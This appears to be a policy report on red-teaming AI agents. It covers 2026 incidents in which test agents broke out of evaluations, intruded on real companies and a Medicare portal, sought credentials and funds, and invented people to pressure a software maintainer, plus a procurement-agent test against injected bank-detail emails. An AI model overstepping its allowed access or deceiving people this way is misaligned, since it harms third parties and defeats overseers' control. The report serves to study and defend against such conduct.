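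The instructions in every run told Claude that it had no internet access. It did have access because Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other and neither had checked. The two affected companies that Anthropic could reach by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* reports that the same contractor's environment also gave OpenAI's models internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. That seems right, because a laboratory that hires a tester depends on the tester's network settings, much as a department that buys an agent depends on the vendor's.

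Anthropic's first count was also too low. In August, while collecting records for METR, it came across runs that its search had missed, and these included a fourth incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, so its total is four incidents in seven runs. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, had already complained that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the first three.

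### The UK institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access to see what they could do with the resources a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided because somebody was careful.

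The activity began on 25 July and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had no staff or software monitoring the runs in real time for this kind of behaviour.

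### Why the rates can't be compared

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, and AISI's ten in 122 are about one in 12. These rates do not show that AISI's tests were nearly 2,000 times as dangerous as Anthropic's, or that Anthropic's agents hardly ever misbehave.

AISI's agents all had permission to use the internet, while Anthropic's figure of 141,006 covers runs from many evaluations in which access was only possible. BTW Media points out that this figure describes how much was reviewed and shouldn't be used to calculate a failure rate. A fairer denominator would be the number of runs connected by mistake. The tasks also differed, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly implied that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the intended task.

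The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted incidents and runs, while AISI counted actions as well. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 16%, but this isn't a meaningful rate, because one run can contain several actions. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent, and the usual calculation of attack success rates is valid only if they are.

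A comparison within AISI's data is fairer because both models faced the same challenge with the same access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 (3%). But what one agent left behind may have raised Mythos 5's figure.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Headlines such as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* have made "rogue" the usual word for these agents. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable calls the label "a dangerous way of deflecting blame" in TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*. His objection has some merit, since people at all three organisations chose the access, tasks and level of monitoring. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

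Anthropic at first took a similar view, saying in July that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model behaves in ways its developers don't want. Claude's written reasoning had described the real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic then reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The company now says it relied too heavily on what the model had written about its own beliefs, and describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

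OpenAI likewise concluded that its breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

"Rogue" is a poor description of these agents if it means they had ambitions of their own. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and AISI says its agents were trying to solve the challenge. OpenAI's case is less clear, because some agents set aside their own tasks to collect access and credentials for the group. "Operational failure" is also a poor label, because it is too mild for an agent that invents people to deceive a stranger. An incident report can avoid the argument over labels by recording separately what the agent did and who gave it the means to do it.

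### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent, in an internal test, to find information about public spending on medicines. On 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read aggregate statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

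OpenAI found the incident around 11 August, while reviewing old test runs. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the gap by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts".

Emails and text messages released to parliament in November show how the news then spread. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

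| September 2026 | Who learned of it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10th, 2.42 am | Nobody | The email arrived in the public inbox |
| 11th, 2.12 pm | Services Australia's security team | Staff found the email in a daily check |
| 14th | The agency's technology executives | Staff began to test whether the flaw was real |
| 15th | More executives, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | Staff confirmed the flaw, rated the impact "low" and took the portal offline |
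| 17th | Advisers to the minister for government services | The minister asked for an urgent meeting |
| 19th | The offices of the prime minister and five other ministers, the AI Safety Institute, and the national cyber security office and coordinator | Several of them contacted the agency |
| 24th | The public | The prime minister announced the breach |

News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the incident and another 29 to tell the agency. The remaining nine days passed within the government.

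Those nine days could still have been shorter. The security team needed the email at once, because only that team could close the flaw, but a daily check delayed it by a day and a half. The AI Safety Institute could have helped to question OpenAI from the 15th, when staff confirmed the flaw. On the 19th, a ministerial adviser asked whether the agency had involved the institute. The agency's security chief said it hadn't, because his staff had concentrated on checking and containing the breach. The adviser suggested telling the institute soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

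Other agencies needed to check their own logs, starting with the health institute that the agent had tried first. On 24 September Marles described the agent's contact with three other sites as normal. One belonged to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. The state's premier later said an OpenAI agent had got into a research database there.

Lawyers and policy staff also needed to review the breach. The agency said in its briefing of 18 September that the breach had no regulatory implications, but within a week Marles said it raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The "low" rating was fair for the data exposed, but it did not reflect that an AI agent had broken into a government website on its own.

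A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said the response "was not good enough" and that in future it would be better to notify people even with only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

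On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. They include mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a set time and work on a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. The government will also create an AI safety regulator. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government hasn't yet announced the reporting deadline. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) notes that the official statement doesn't define an out-of-control model.

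### Rules of engagement for testing an agent

The rules of a conventional red team restrict people, who generally know which company they are attacking. These incidents suggest what rules to add when the agent being tested can act on its own.

Somebody other than the test's builder should check that the environment is isolated by trying to get out of it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the settings before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. This would probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular, but it leaves the contractor checking its own work, so a laboratory should repeat the check. For a test copy of the procurement agent, a colleague from outside the team could try to email a real supplier.

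The instructions should state which targets and actions are in scope, and the task should be solvable within that scope. Anthropic now tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second may turn out to be false. Both Anthropic and AISI have added checks that tasks are solvable.

A named person must have the authority to stop the test and a rule for when to use it. At OpenAI on 27 June, the on-call staff investigated and let the run continue. The company now expects teams that receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rightly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

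All three organisations have introduced or expanded live monitoring. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. However, it says one of its after-the-fact monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because that monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A monitor should therefore judge where the agent is connecting and what it is doing there, whatever reasons the agent gives. The companies ran these tests themselves on incidents they already understood, so the monitors might still miss a new kind of incident.

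Network limits have changed the most. OpenAI is restricting outbound connections to a short list of approved destinations, Anthropic's rules for cyber tests block the internet by default, and AISI will now require a reason for allowing it. The organisations have written much less about spending. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account. It looked for money to pay for one, and tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency. A cap on the tester's own budget wouldn't have prevented that, so the rules should also forbid the agent from obtaining funds or opening accounts. A limit on running time would also help. Anthropic's incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, long enough for a person to have checked on the agent.

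Before the test, the team should list the outside organisations its agent could plausibly reach, such as code-sharing sites, cloud providers and any real company with the same name as a fictional target, and find a security contact at each. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of its three victims when it published its report. AISI had no trouble contacting GitHub, which hosts the software project its agent attacked, and the two worked together to remove what the agent had left and to notify users. A government body should also list the national cyber agency, so that a warning doesn't depend on one inbox. OpenAI's new plan covers who decides on notifying affected parties, and Kwon promised to use "all the right channels", but a list made in advance would speed up the warning.

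Finally, the rules need a deadline for notifying affected organisations. Anthropic wrote to the affected companies three days after identifying its first three incidents. OpenAI took 29 days to give notice in the Medicare case, but later told New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. Kwon credited the faster notice to live monitoring. A 48-hour limit is therefore realistic for a first notice, even if it includes only which system the agent entered and when.

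On the four levels of evidence, most of these changes are fixes. The best evidence of a retest comes from Anthropic, which built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. That is a clear improvement, but 30% is far too high to relax the other rules.

### The UK's plans for incidents and near misses

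The UK government announced its own response on 12 October 2026. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a speech quoted by Professional Security that officials would work out how to contain incidents involving AI agents and "how those affected can be supported". Support matters because an affected body may have no contract with the AI company and no expertise in agents, as Services Australia found. The work will involve AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.

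The government will also amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and to ensure that the serious ones can be properly reviewed. Neal Swaelens, head of Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that success would depend on which organisations the rules cover and how they define an incident. He also argued that reporting won't help much unless organisations watch their agents closely enough to catch incidents as they happen.

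The summer's events support his view. OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission by late May, more than six weeks before they entered Hugging Face, and a near-miss report then might have brought in outside help. But the on-call staff who saw similar activity in June didn't think it serious enough to stop a test, so they probably wouldn't have reported it to a regulator. A useful definition of a near miss would list specific events that must be reported whether or not anyone thinks harm was likely, such as an agent leaving its sandbox or contacting a system outside the agreed scope.

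## Why red-team findings do not always lead to change

Somebody often notices a weakness in time, but whether it gets fixed depends a good deal on who that person works for and what the repair would cost. An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission in May 2026, but the people who led the response in July didn't know about the agents' message board.

### Testing AI in China

For *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people who did AI red-teaming in China or worked close to it. They recruited through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked interviewees to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to improve their questions, so their counts are out of the remaining 15 people. Six of those tested AI or managed its risks inside tech companies, two worked for outsourcing firms, two worked on government projects and five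 were university researchers. More than half had less than a year's red-teaming experience.

One tester at a tech company described a day of reading about new threats, planning a test with colleagues, simulating the attack, and writing a report that suggests repairs to the departments concerned. Others had much narrower jobs. At a social media platform, the four people overseeing a bot that comments on users' posts divided a keyword list among themselves and discussed only those keywords. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the bot would repeat any of them.

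When testers had no list, they took their targets from clients, developers' hints, or aggressive users whom the company had recruited to attack the system. Ren and colleagues also set out to study how teams assess risk, but they report little about how anyone rated the seriousness of a finding. Testers gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were protecting. A tester who can't say who would get hurt will struggle to persuade a manager that a flaw is serious.

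### Resistance, inertia and "mediocracy"

Ren and colleagues describe three obstacles, including "organisational resistance", where testers find a serious flaw and the organisation refuses to make the large change it requires. Late testing makes this resistance more likely. Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described red-teaming just before release.

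In one project, testers attacked weather prediction software. They got in through a back door, paused the sensors that fed the AI system, and generated fake disaster reports. Leaders at first liked the reports and thought they might work as social media promotion. When they understood the implications, they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. According to a tester, the defenders could not fix the flaw because it was part of the system's basic design.

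"Organisational inertia" means that a red team finds little because its working conditions discourage a proper search. The expert who tested the government chatbot said a manager told the team, "Use your imaginations." The manager assumed that engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. This assumption is risky because developers often leave published attacks unfixed, and it steers testers away from the attacks an ordinary criminal would try first.

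Ren and colleagues use "mediocracy" to describe an organisation that accepts a finding and then removes only the worst of the harm. An engineer at an e-commerce platform said her company put shareholders first because regulators were unlikely to single it out. On compliance with AI safety rules, she said, "we'll aim to be the second least". Keyword testing encourages the same attitude, because a bot can pass by avoiding every listed term and still give dangerous advice.

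Some organisations did better. A company testing a therapy chatbot arranged for a counsellor to follow up when a test user showed signs of distress.

### Where a finding can get lost

Suppose a procurement agent is due to go live in three weeks, and a junior tester wonders whether a supplier's email could make it change bank details.

A tester may never try a particular attack if her manager has given her a list of offensive terms to work through. If she tries it and it works, she has to tell her manager, who may not want to hear it. One tester at an outsourcing firm said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Testers often lack the standing to refuse such requests. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

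If her report gets through, the developers may rate the problem as a medium-level fault in how the model handles email, because nobody has asked finance how much a changed account number could cost. The US Department of Defense has had a similar problem with the findings of red teams that attack its networks and weapons systems. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020), auditors found in 2012 that parts of the department weren't effectively fixing the weaknesses these teams discovered, and eight years later they still weren't doing so consistently. These parts of the department had failed to assess what the weaknesses meant for their missions, set priorities for repairs, or share the red teams' reports with everyone concerned.

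Someone then has to take responsibility for fixing the problem. Procurement runs the agent, finance keeps the bank details and IT sets the permissions, so each can reasonably say the repair is somebody else's job. The DoD Inspector General found that no organisation in the department was responsible for making sure repairs happened.

The delays are easier to trace at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), whose undercover testers try to carry guns and fake bombs through US airport security. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, follows nine weaknesses that one of TSA's testing offices had submitted since 2015 to a new agency-wide process for fixing them. Three went four, five and seven months without anyone to lead the repair. By September 2018 TSA had closed only one of the nine, two years after it was submitted, because the office concerned had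 changed its policy. TSA blamed some of the delays on staff and leadership changes. It had put temporary measures in place for some of the weaknesses, but as of June 2019 it still hadn't closed any of the nine through the repairs that the process was meant to produce (GAO, 2019).

A manager may also reasonably decide to leave a weakness alone. Majumdar and colleagues say organisations don't need to address every risk that a red team identifies. But an outsider can't tell such a decision from neglect unless somebody records the reason. GAO (2008) reported that TSA's leaders received regular briefings and recommendations based on the covert tests, but the agency had no systematic way to ensure that anyone considered the recommendations or recorded the reasons for rejecting them.

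A weakness has to be tested for, reported, rated properly, assigned an owner and repaired, and even modest losses at each of these five stages compound. If a weakness had an 80% chance of getting through each stage, only about a third of weaknesses would be repaired (0.8 to the power of 5 is 0.33). The 80% is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figures for AI red-teaming.

### What the test data leaves out

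A team can also miss weaknesses because of the material it tests with. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, collections of prompts or conversations meant to make a model misbehave. The researchers searched public code and data sites, found 107 suitable people and invited 76. Of the 22 who accepted, 15 were PhD students and only three came from industry.

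Twenty of the 22 interviewees treated red-teaming as searching a practically endless set of prompts for as many different ones as possible that break the model. The other two treated it as detecting unacceptable content, such as hate speech or self-contradiction, using categories fixed in advance. Nineteen of the 22 studied only single questions and answers, so they would miss an attack that builds up over several messages. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming.

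Ten of the interviewees reused other people's datasets, which meant adopting the creators' ideas of harm. One removed 100 copyright prompts from a dataset because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. These datasets can also look more thorough than they are. Another interviewee found that a dataset with more than 100 harmful actions mostly repeated the same ones in different words. A team that borrowed such a dataset for the procurement agent could run thousands of tests without trying to change a bank account.

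Many interviewees also used AI models to judge the results, mainly because of the volume. One had run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, too many for people to read. But an AI judge can score the same prompt differently on different runs, and a simple keyword filter may flag a harmless answer because it contains a suspicious word. Testers can also disagree about whether an attack succeeded, for example when a model answers a question about bomb-making with fictional instructions. Eight interviewees included some human checking. One warned that researchers don't scrutinise the AI judges enough before relying on them.

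When an unreliable judge scores a red-team test, the developers may rerun it and get a lower score. That gives them a fair reason to dispute the report, and the manager who receives it may dismiss the real weaknesses along with the false ones.

Ren and colleagues found much less use of automation. Eleven of their 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated tools but avoided the available ones, saying they were inaccurate or didn't meet their needs. The difference may arise because a team checking one company's product can read many of the answers itself, whereas a researcher comparing attacks across several models usually can't.

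### How much weight the interviews can bear

The interviews are good evidence that these obstacles exist, but not of how common they are. Snowball recruitment tends to find people who know each other and may share the same complaints. Many of Ren and colleagues' interviewees were too new to the job to have seen what happened to a finding a year later. We also have only the tester's account of the weather project. His leaders might have said the attacks went beyond what they had agreed to.

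Neither study focused on agent security in public bodies. Ren and colleagues chose people whose work concerned harm to users, and excluded two who tested AI in textile factories. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues excluded work on security exploits. Some of the Chinese findings may also depend on local rules. A public body elsewhere probably wouldn't get a government list of banned words, although it might well have a compliance checklist that testers follow just as narrowly. Neither study counted how many findings led to repairs or measured whether harm fell.

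The US audits fill part of this gap because they examined what public bodies did about specific weaknesses. They cover military networks and airports, but they confirm that weaknesses can go unfixed for years even in large organisations that pay for skilled red teams. In the interviews, findings often stalled because somebody powerful didn't want them, whereas the audits suggest that the main problem was that nobody was responsible for acting on them. A braver red team might help with the first problem, but not much with the second.

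### Independent or embedded testers

Ren and colleagues want organisations to red-team throughout development. The best argument for this is that early changes take less work. If a tester joins the procurement agent's developers in the first month and points out that the agent shouldn't be able to edit bank details, they can change the design in an afternoon. Three weeks before launch, the same advice could mean rebuilding the agent and missing the launch date, so managers have a strong reason to reject it. Testers who raise problems early also seem less like opponents.

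The main drawback of embedding testers is that they may stop thinking like attackers. A university researcher interviewed by Ren and colleagues said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, where the model is already defended. To counter this, Ren and colleagues suggest bringing in members of the public and using lists of known risks to find blind spots. Embedded testers may also depend on the product manager for promotion.

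An independent team that reports to senior management can bypass that manager. It also has less reason to make the results look good. TSA's airport tests provide some rare evidence on this. Local airport staff and visiting testers from headquarters ran the same covert tests, and GAO compared their results from about 15,600 tests in 2017 and 2018. At passenger checkpoints, local testers consistently recorded higher detection rates than headquarters testers, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable results. For checked baggage, the gap was within that limit.

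GAO saw some likely reasons, none of which requires dishonesty. At one airport the official in charge of the local tests stood at the checkpoint during testing, and at another a screener said staff recognised the test bag because the testers always used the same one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of independence, though, because the headquarters testers also had more training, and about 80 local teams built their own fake bombs, some of which may have been easier to spot. TSA later decided that neither group's results were reliable enough for national analysis and designed a new test with standard items and specially trained teams.

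The main drawback of an independent team is that it can find a weakness but can't repair it. The TSA office that submitted the nine weaknesses was separate from the one that ran airport screening, and it reported directly to the agency's leaders. But its officials told GAO that before 2015 it lacked the authority to make other offices share what was needed for repairs. TSA created the new process partly to secure that cooperation, but repairs were still slow. An independent team also knows less about the system, and if it joins only at the end, it will meet the resistance that Ren and colleagues describe.

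Nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements for AI agents. For an agent that can make payments, the airport results are a good reason not to let the developers' colleagues run the only test managers see before approving it. Embedded testers are still worth having earlier, when their advice is easy to follow. With either arrangement, someone has to be responsible for fixing what the testers find. TSA's 2019 rules require the agency to name an owner within 60 days, assign an executive sponsor, review progress every quarter and refer missed deadlines to its most senior leaders. GAO's *Aviation Security* web page lists the recommendations behind these rules as implemented because TSA wrote the rules, so that status doesn't show whether TSA fixed the nine weaknesses.

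## How a large organisation can run the whole process

Besides giving every finding an owner, an organisation has to know which agents it has, decide which attacks to try, and take access away from an agent that fails. The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, which supplied the procurement scenario, is the closest thing to official instructions for all of this.

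### What the six agencies recommend

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups, each with an invented example:

- **Privilege:** the procurement agent has more access than its task needs.
- **Design and configuration:** a customer support agent checks its permissions only at start-up, so an attacker who takes over its scheduling tool can keep using them.
- **Behaviour:** an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to clean up the firewall logs as well, and it deletes them.
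- **Structural:** several agents hand tasks to one another, and a malicious tool that one of them picks spreads false information to the rest.
- **Accountability:** several agents approve a payment between them, and nobody can tell from the logs which one went wrong.

The threat-modelling guidance advises organisations to work from current lists of threats to agents, such as OWASP's, and to choose controls that address those threats. It also advises them to write and test an incident response procedure for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. Outsiders should regularly review any system with wide privileges.

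A large organisation can red-team an agent by trying it in a sandbox before it goes live, looking for loopholes and unexpected abilities, and attacking groups of agents together. Under progressive deployment, the agent starts with little access and autonomy, and the organisation uses continuous evaluation to decide when to increase or reduce either.

The agencies are much stricter about which tasks agents should do, and recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive ones. Paying a $2 million invoice is plainly not low-risk. An organisation that follows this advice would not give the procurement agent a payment tool, and could skip the programme below. The programme is for organisations that want to use agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks, or that can't yet tell whether a task is low-risk.

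### The gap for a department that buys an agent

In their guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners cover red-teaming in the section on developing agents, which is mainly for developers and vendors, and threat modelling in the section on deployment, which is for vendors and operators. They suggest that operators consult the development section when choosing an agent.

A department that buys a procurement agent could easily read only the parts meant for operators, map the threats and assume that the vendor had done the red-teaming. The vendor may well have attacked its product, but with its own test mailbox and made-up suppliers. It can't have tested the department's approval rules, its supplier records or the clerks who check payments. So the agent could start work before anybody had red-teamed it with the department's own setup.

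The agencies don't intend this. They also list regular red-team exercises among the practices for operating an agent, and an appendix lists threat modelling as part of development. But an exercise during operation would find the problem only after the agent had gone live.

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) uses the opposite order. The checklist in its *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* puts threat modelling under development, and a red-team exercise or independent check under deployment. A buyer who read only the deployment part would remember to red-team but might leave the threat model to the developer. The companion document, *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), puts threat modelling under design and red-teaming under development, so even one agency's two publications differ on when to do each.

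Who does the work matters more than what the phases are called. A buyer needs to do both the threat mapping and the red-teaming itself, on its own set-up, before giving the agent live access.

### A programme in eight steps

The last column of the table shows what supports each step. "Official advice" means a government body recommends the step for AI systems. "Evidence" means a case or test showed that the step, or its absence, made a difference, often in a system without AI. "Inference" means the step is a reasonable conclusion from other cases. Nobody seems to have tested the eight steps together.

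| Step | Who takes part | Record | What triggers a repeat | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. List agents and owners** | IT, purchasing staff, every department | Register of agents, owners, accounts and permissions | A new agent, tool or owner, and a monthly check | Official advice |
| **2. Hold a mapping workshop** | Owners of everything the agent touches, security staff, someone who does the work daily | Map of attack paths | A new permission, data source or connection | Official advice on mapping; evidence from New York, without AI; inference for the joint workshop |
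| **3. Choose paths to test** | The workshop group and the executive who would answer for the loss | Ranked list, with reasons for leaving paths out | A changed map, or an incident elsewhere | Inference from bank testing |
| **4. Write the rules** | Red team, agent's owner, security staff, lawyers | Signed rules of engagement | Every new test | Evidence from the incidents of 2026 |
| **5. Test in a copy, then in limited live use** | Red team, IT, a few informed managers | Log of every attempt, including failures | A new model, new instructions or a new permission | Official advice; evidence that such tests find weaknesses |
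| **6. Give each finding an owner and deadline** | Agent's owner, the department that can make the repair, an executive | List of findings, owners, dates and risks | A missed deadline, or an owner who leaves | Evidence from US audits that findings stall without an owner |
| **7. Retest** | Red team, with a new tester if possible | Results for the old attacks and for new variants | Every repair and every model update | Official advice; evidence from replayed attacks |
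| **8. Widen, restrict or withdraw access** | The executive who owns the risk, and every affected department | Signed decision with an expiry date | The expiry date, a failed retest or an incident | Official advice; inference for the expiry date |

A register that relies on people to report their agents will be out of date within weeks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend periodically comparing the register with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent that isn't listed. Refusing access gives departments a strong reason to register their agents.

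Even so, the register can miss AI inside ordinary software. ATARC is a US non-profit that brings federal officials and companies together. In its white paper *Adopting an AI-Enhanced Risk-Based Approach for Cybersecurity Efficiency*, unnamed participants described agencies buying commercial products with built-in AI, often without a clear account of where it operates. Switching the AI off may remove features that the agency needs. Purchasing staff can help by asking at each renewal whether the product has gained an agent since the last renewal.

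The usual lists of roles in AI projects are a poor guide for the workshop. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) reduces the recommendations of 52 guidance documents to 232 implementation steps and matches them to 19 kinds of team. Its table gives the finance team the role of providing money. That is reasonable in a general guide to adopting AI, but a mapping workshop includes finance staff because they know how payments go wrong.

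Not every attack begins with an email, so the group should also ask who could take over each piece of software that gives the agents instructions. One scenario in NCSC-IE's risk assessment involves a tax authority whose agents triage cases and start refunds. A criminal exploits a flaw in the software that coordinates the agents, then uses them to bypass the fraud checks and pay out false refunds. The group would miss this attack if it only asked who can write to the agents.

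### What the Cloud Security Alliance guide covers

Testers looking for attacks to try can start with the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025). An unsigned web summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists its 12 categories of threat. Three of them would add something to a test of the procurement agent:

- **Checker out of the loop:** testers push the agent past a limit while the person who should approve the action is unavailable, and time how long it takes to report the problem. They could send the false invoice on a day when the finance office is closed.
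- **Blast radius:** testers take the agent's credentials, as if they had already compromised it, and see what else they can reach.
- **Untraceability:** testers try to act without leaving a usable trail, then check whether investigators can reconstruct what happened.

The suggested measures include how often attacks succeed, how long they take to detect and contain, and how many malicious actions nobody noticed. The last matters most, but an organisation can only count unnoticed actions if the testers keep their own complete record of what they did.

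No organisation can test everything. *AI Agent Security* (Smith, 2025), a trade-press article about the guide, describes red-teaming as a way to view agents as a portfolio, weighing the value of each against its risk. If an agent saves a few hours a month and can edit bank details, the organisation should probably remove that permission before spending a week red-teaming the agent.

The alliance recommends the guide to testers, developers, security architects and AI safety professionals. It leaves out threat modelling, which the alliance covers separately in MAESTRO. The guide's four phases (preparation, execution, analysis and reporting) roughly match steps 3 to 5, and the final report includes some advice on repairs. An organisation that used only the guide would get good attacks and a thorough report, but no one would be responsible for repairs and no time would be set for a retest.

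### One attack path through a full cycle

All the numbers in this example are invented. The procurement agent is on the register, with the head of procurement as its owner. The workshop has produced the map described earlier, which includes a path where an attacker uses a supplier's mailbox to send new bank details. This path scored 20 out of 25, so the group tests it first. The rules limit the red team to a copy of the system with made-up suppliers and a dummy bank, and the IT duty manager can stop the test at any time.

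| Round | What the testers send | False payments |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 20 hostile emails, 10 times each | 34 of 200 |
| First retest, old attacks | The same 20 emails, 10 times each | 0 of 200 |
| First retest, variants | 10 new emails, 10 times each | 18 of 100 |
| Second retest | All 30 earlier emails and 10 new ones, 10 times each | 0 of 400 |
| Pilot with live staff | 12 false bank accounts, through the agent's account | 1 of 12 |
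| Pilot, after a repair | 12 more | 0 of 12 |

In the first test, 17% of attempts end in a false payment. Three of the 20 emails each work nine times in ten and cause 27 of the 34 false payments, while 12 never work. An attacker who found one of those three would need only one or two tries, so the finding lists them separately from the average.

The responsible executive assigns the finding to the head of payments, because finance controls the supplier records, and sets a 30-day deadline. IT then removes the agent's permission to edit bank details. If a supplier reports a change, a clerk phones the number in the signed contract.

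For the retest, the testers do not switch on the other planned control, which flags sessions that have read outside mail. If both controls were on, a pass wouldn't show whether the first one worked.

The original 20 emails now fail every time, and a team in a hurry would close the finding. But one tester, posing as the supplier, writes an email saying that a new subsidiary will send its invoices from now on. The agent can no longer change a supplier's record, but it can still create one, so it adds the subsidiary with the attacker's account number and pays the invoice. No clerk phones to check, because no existing supplier's details have changed. Versions of this trick succeed in 18 of 100 attempts.

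The map recorded that the agent could "read and edit" supplier records, but nobody had asked whether editing included adding a supplier. The group goes back to step 2 for an hour and lists every way a new bank account can enter the payment system. It finds a third, a form for one-off refunds.

IT then adds a check to the payment tool itself. The check blocks payments to any account that a clerk hasn't confirmed by phone, however the account got into the system. The repair is three weeks late, and the head of payments records why.

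None of the 400 attempts in the second retest succeeds. The rule of three would put the true success rate below 0.75%, but the testers used only 40 different emails, which weakens that estimate. A better reason for confidence is that the check runs in ordinary software, so no wording of an email can stop it from requiring the phone call, and the attacker now has to get past the clerk.

The copy has no clerks, so the organisation tests them in a pilot. For eight weeks, the agent works with five real suppliers and can pay up to $5,000 at a time. Testers also use the agent's account to submit 12 false bank accounts, all of which belong to the organisation. Only two managers in finance know about this in advance. Clerks stop 11 of the 12. They miss the other on the last day of the month, when a clerk in a rush phones the number in the email instead of the one in the contract and reaches a tester.

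Finance redesigns the form so that it shows only the number from the contract. In a repeat test over the following weeks, clerks stop all 12 false accounts. This is encouraging, but it would not be very surprising even if clerks typically missed one false account in five.

The executive then makes three decisions about the agent's access:

- **Widen:** it can work with 60 suppliers instead of five.
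- **Restrict:** it can still pay no more than $5,000 at a time, and now no more than $20,000 a day, so that an attacker can't split a large theft into small payments. A person orders anything bigger.
- **Withdraw:** it can no longer create suppliers, because nobody in procurement can think of a reason why it should.

The daily limit probably protects the organisation more than any of the test results, because it cuts the most the agent could lose in a day from millions of dollars to $20,000.

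The decision expires after six months. Four months in, the vendor replaces the model, so the testers send the 40 emails again, along with some new ones. The software that sends them already exists, so repeating the test takes an afternoon.

### A central team, departmental teams or both

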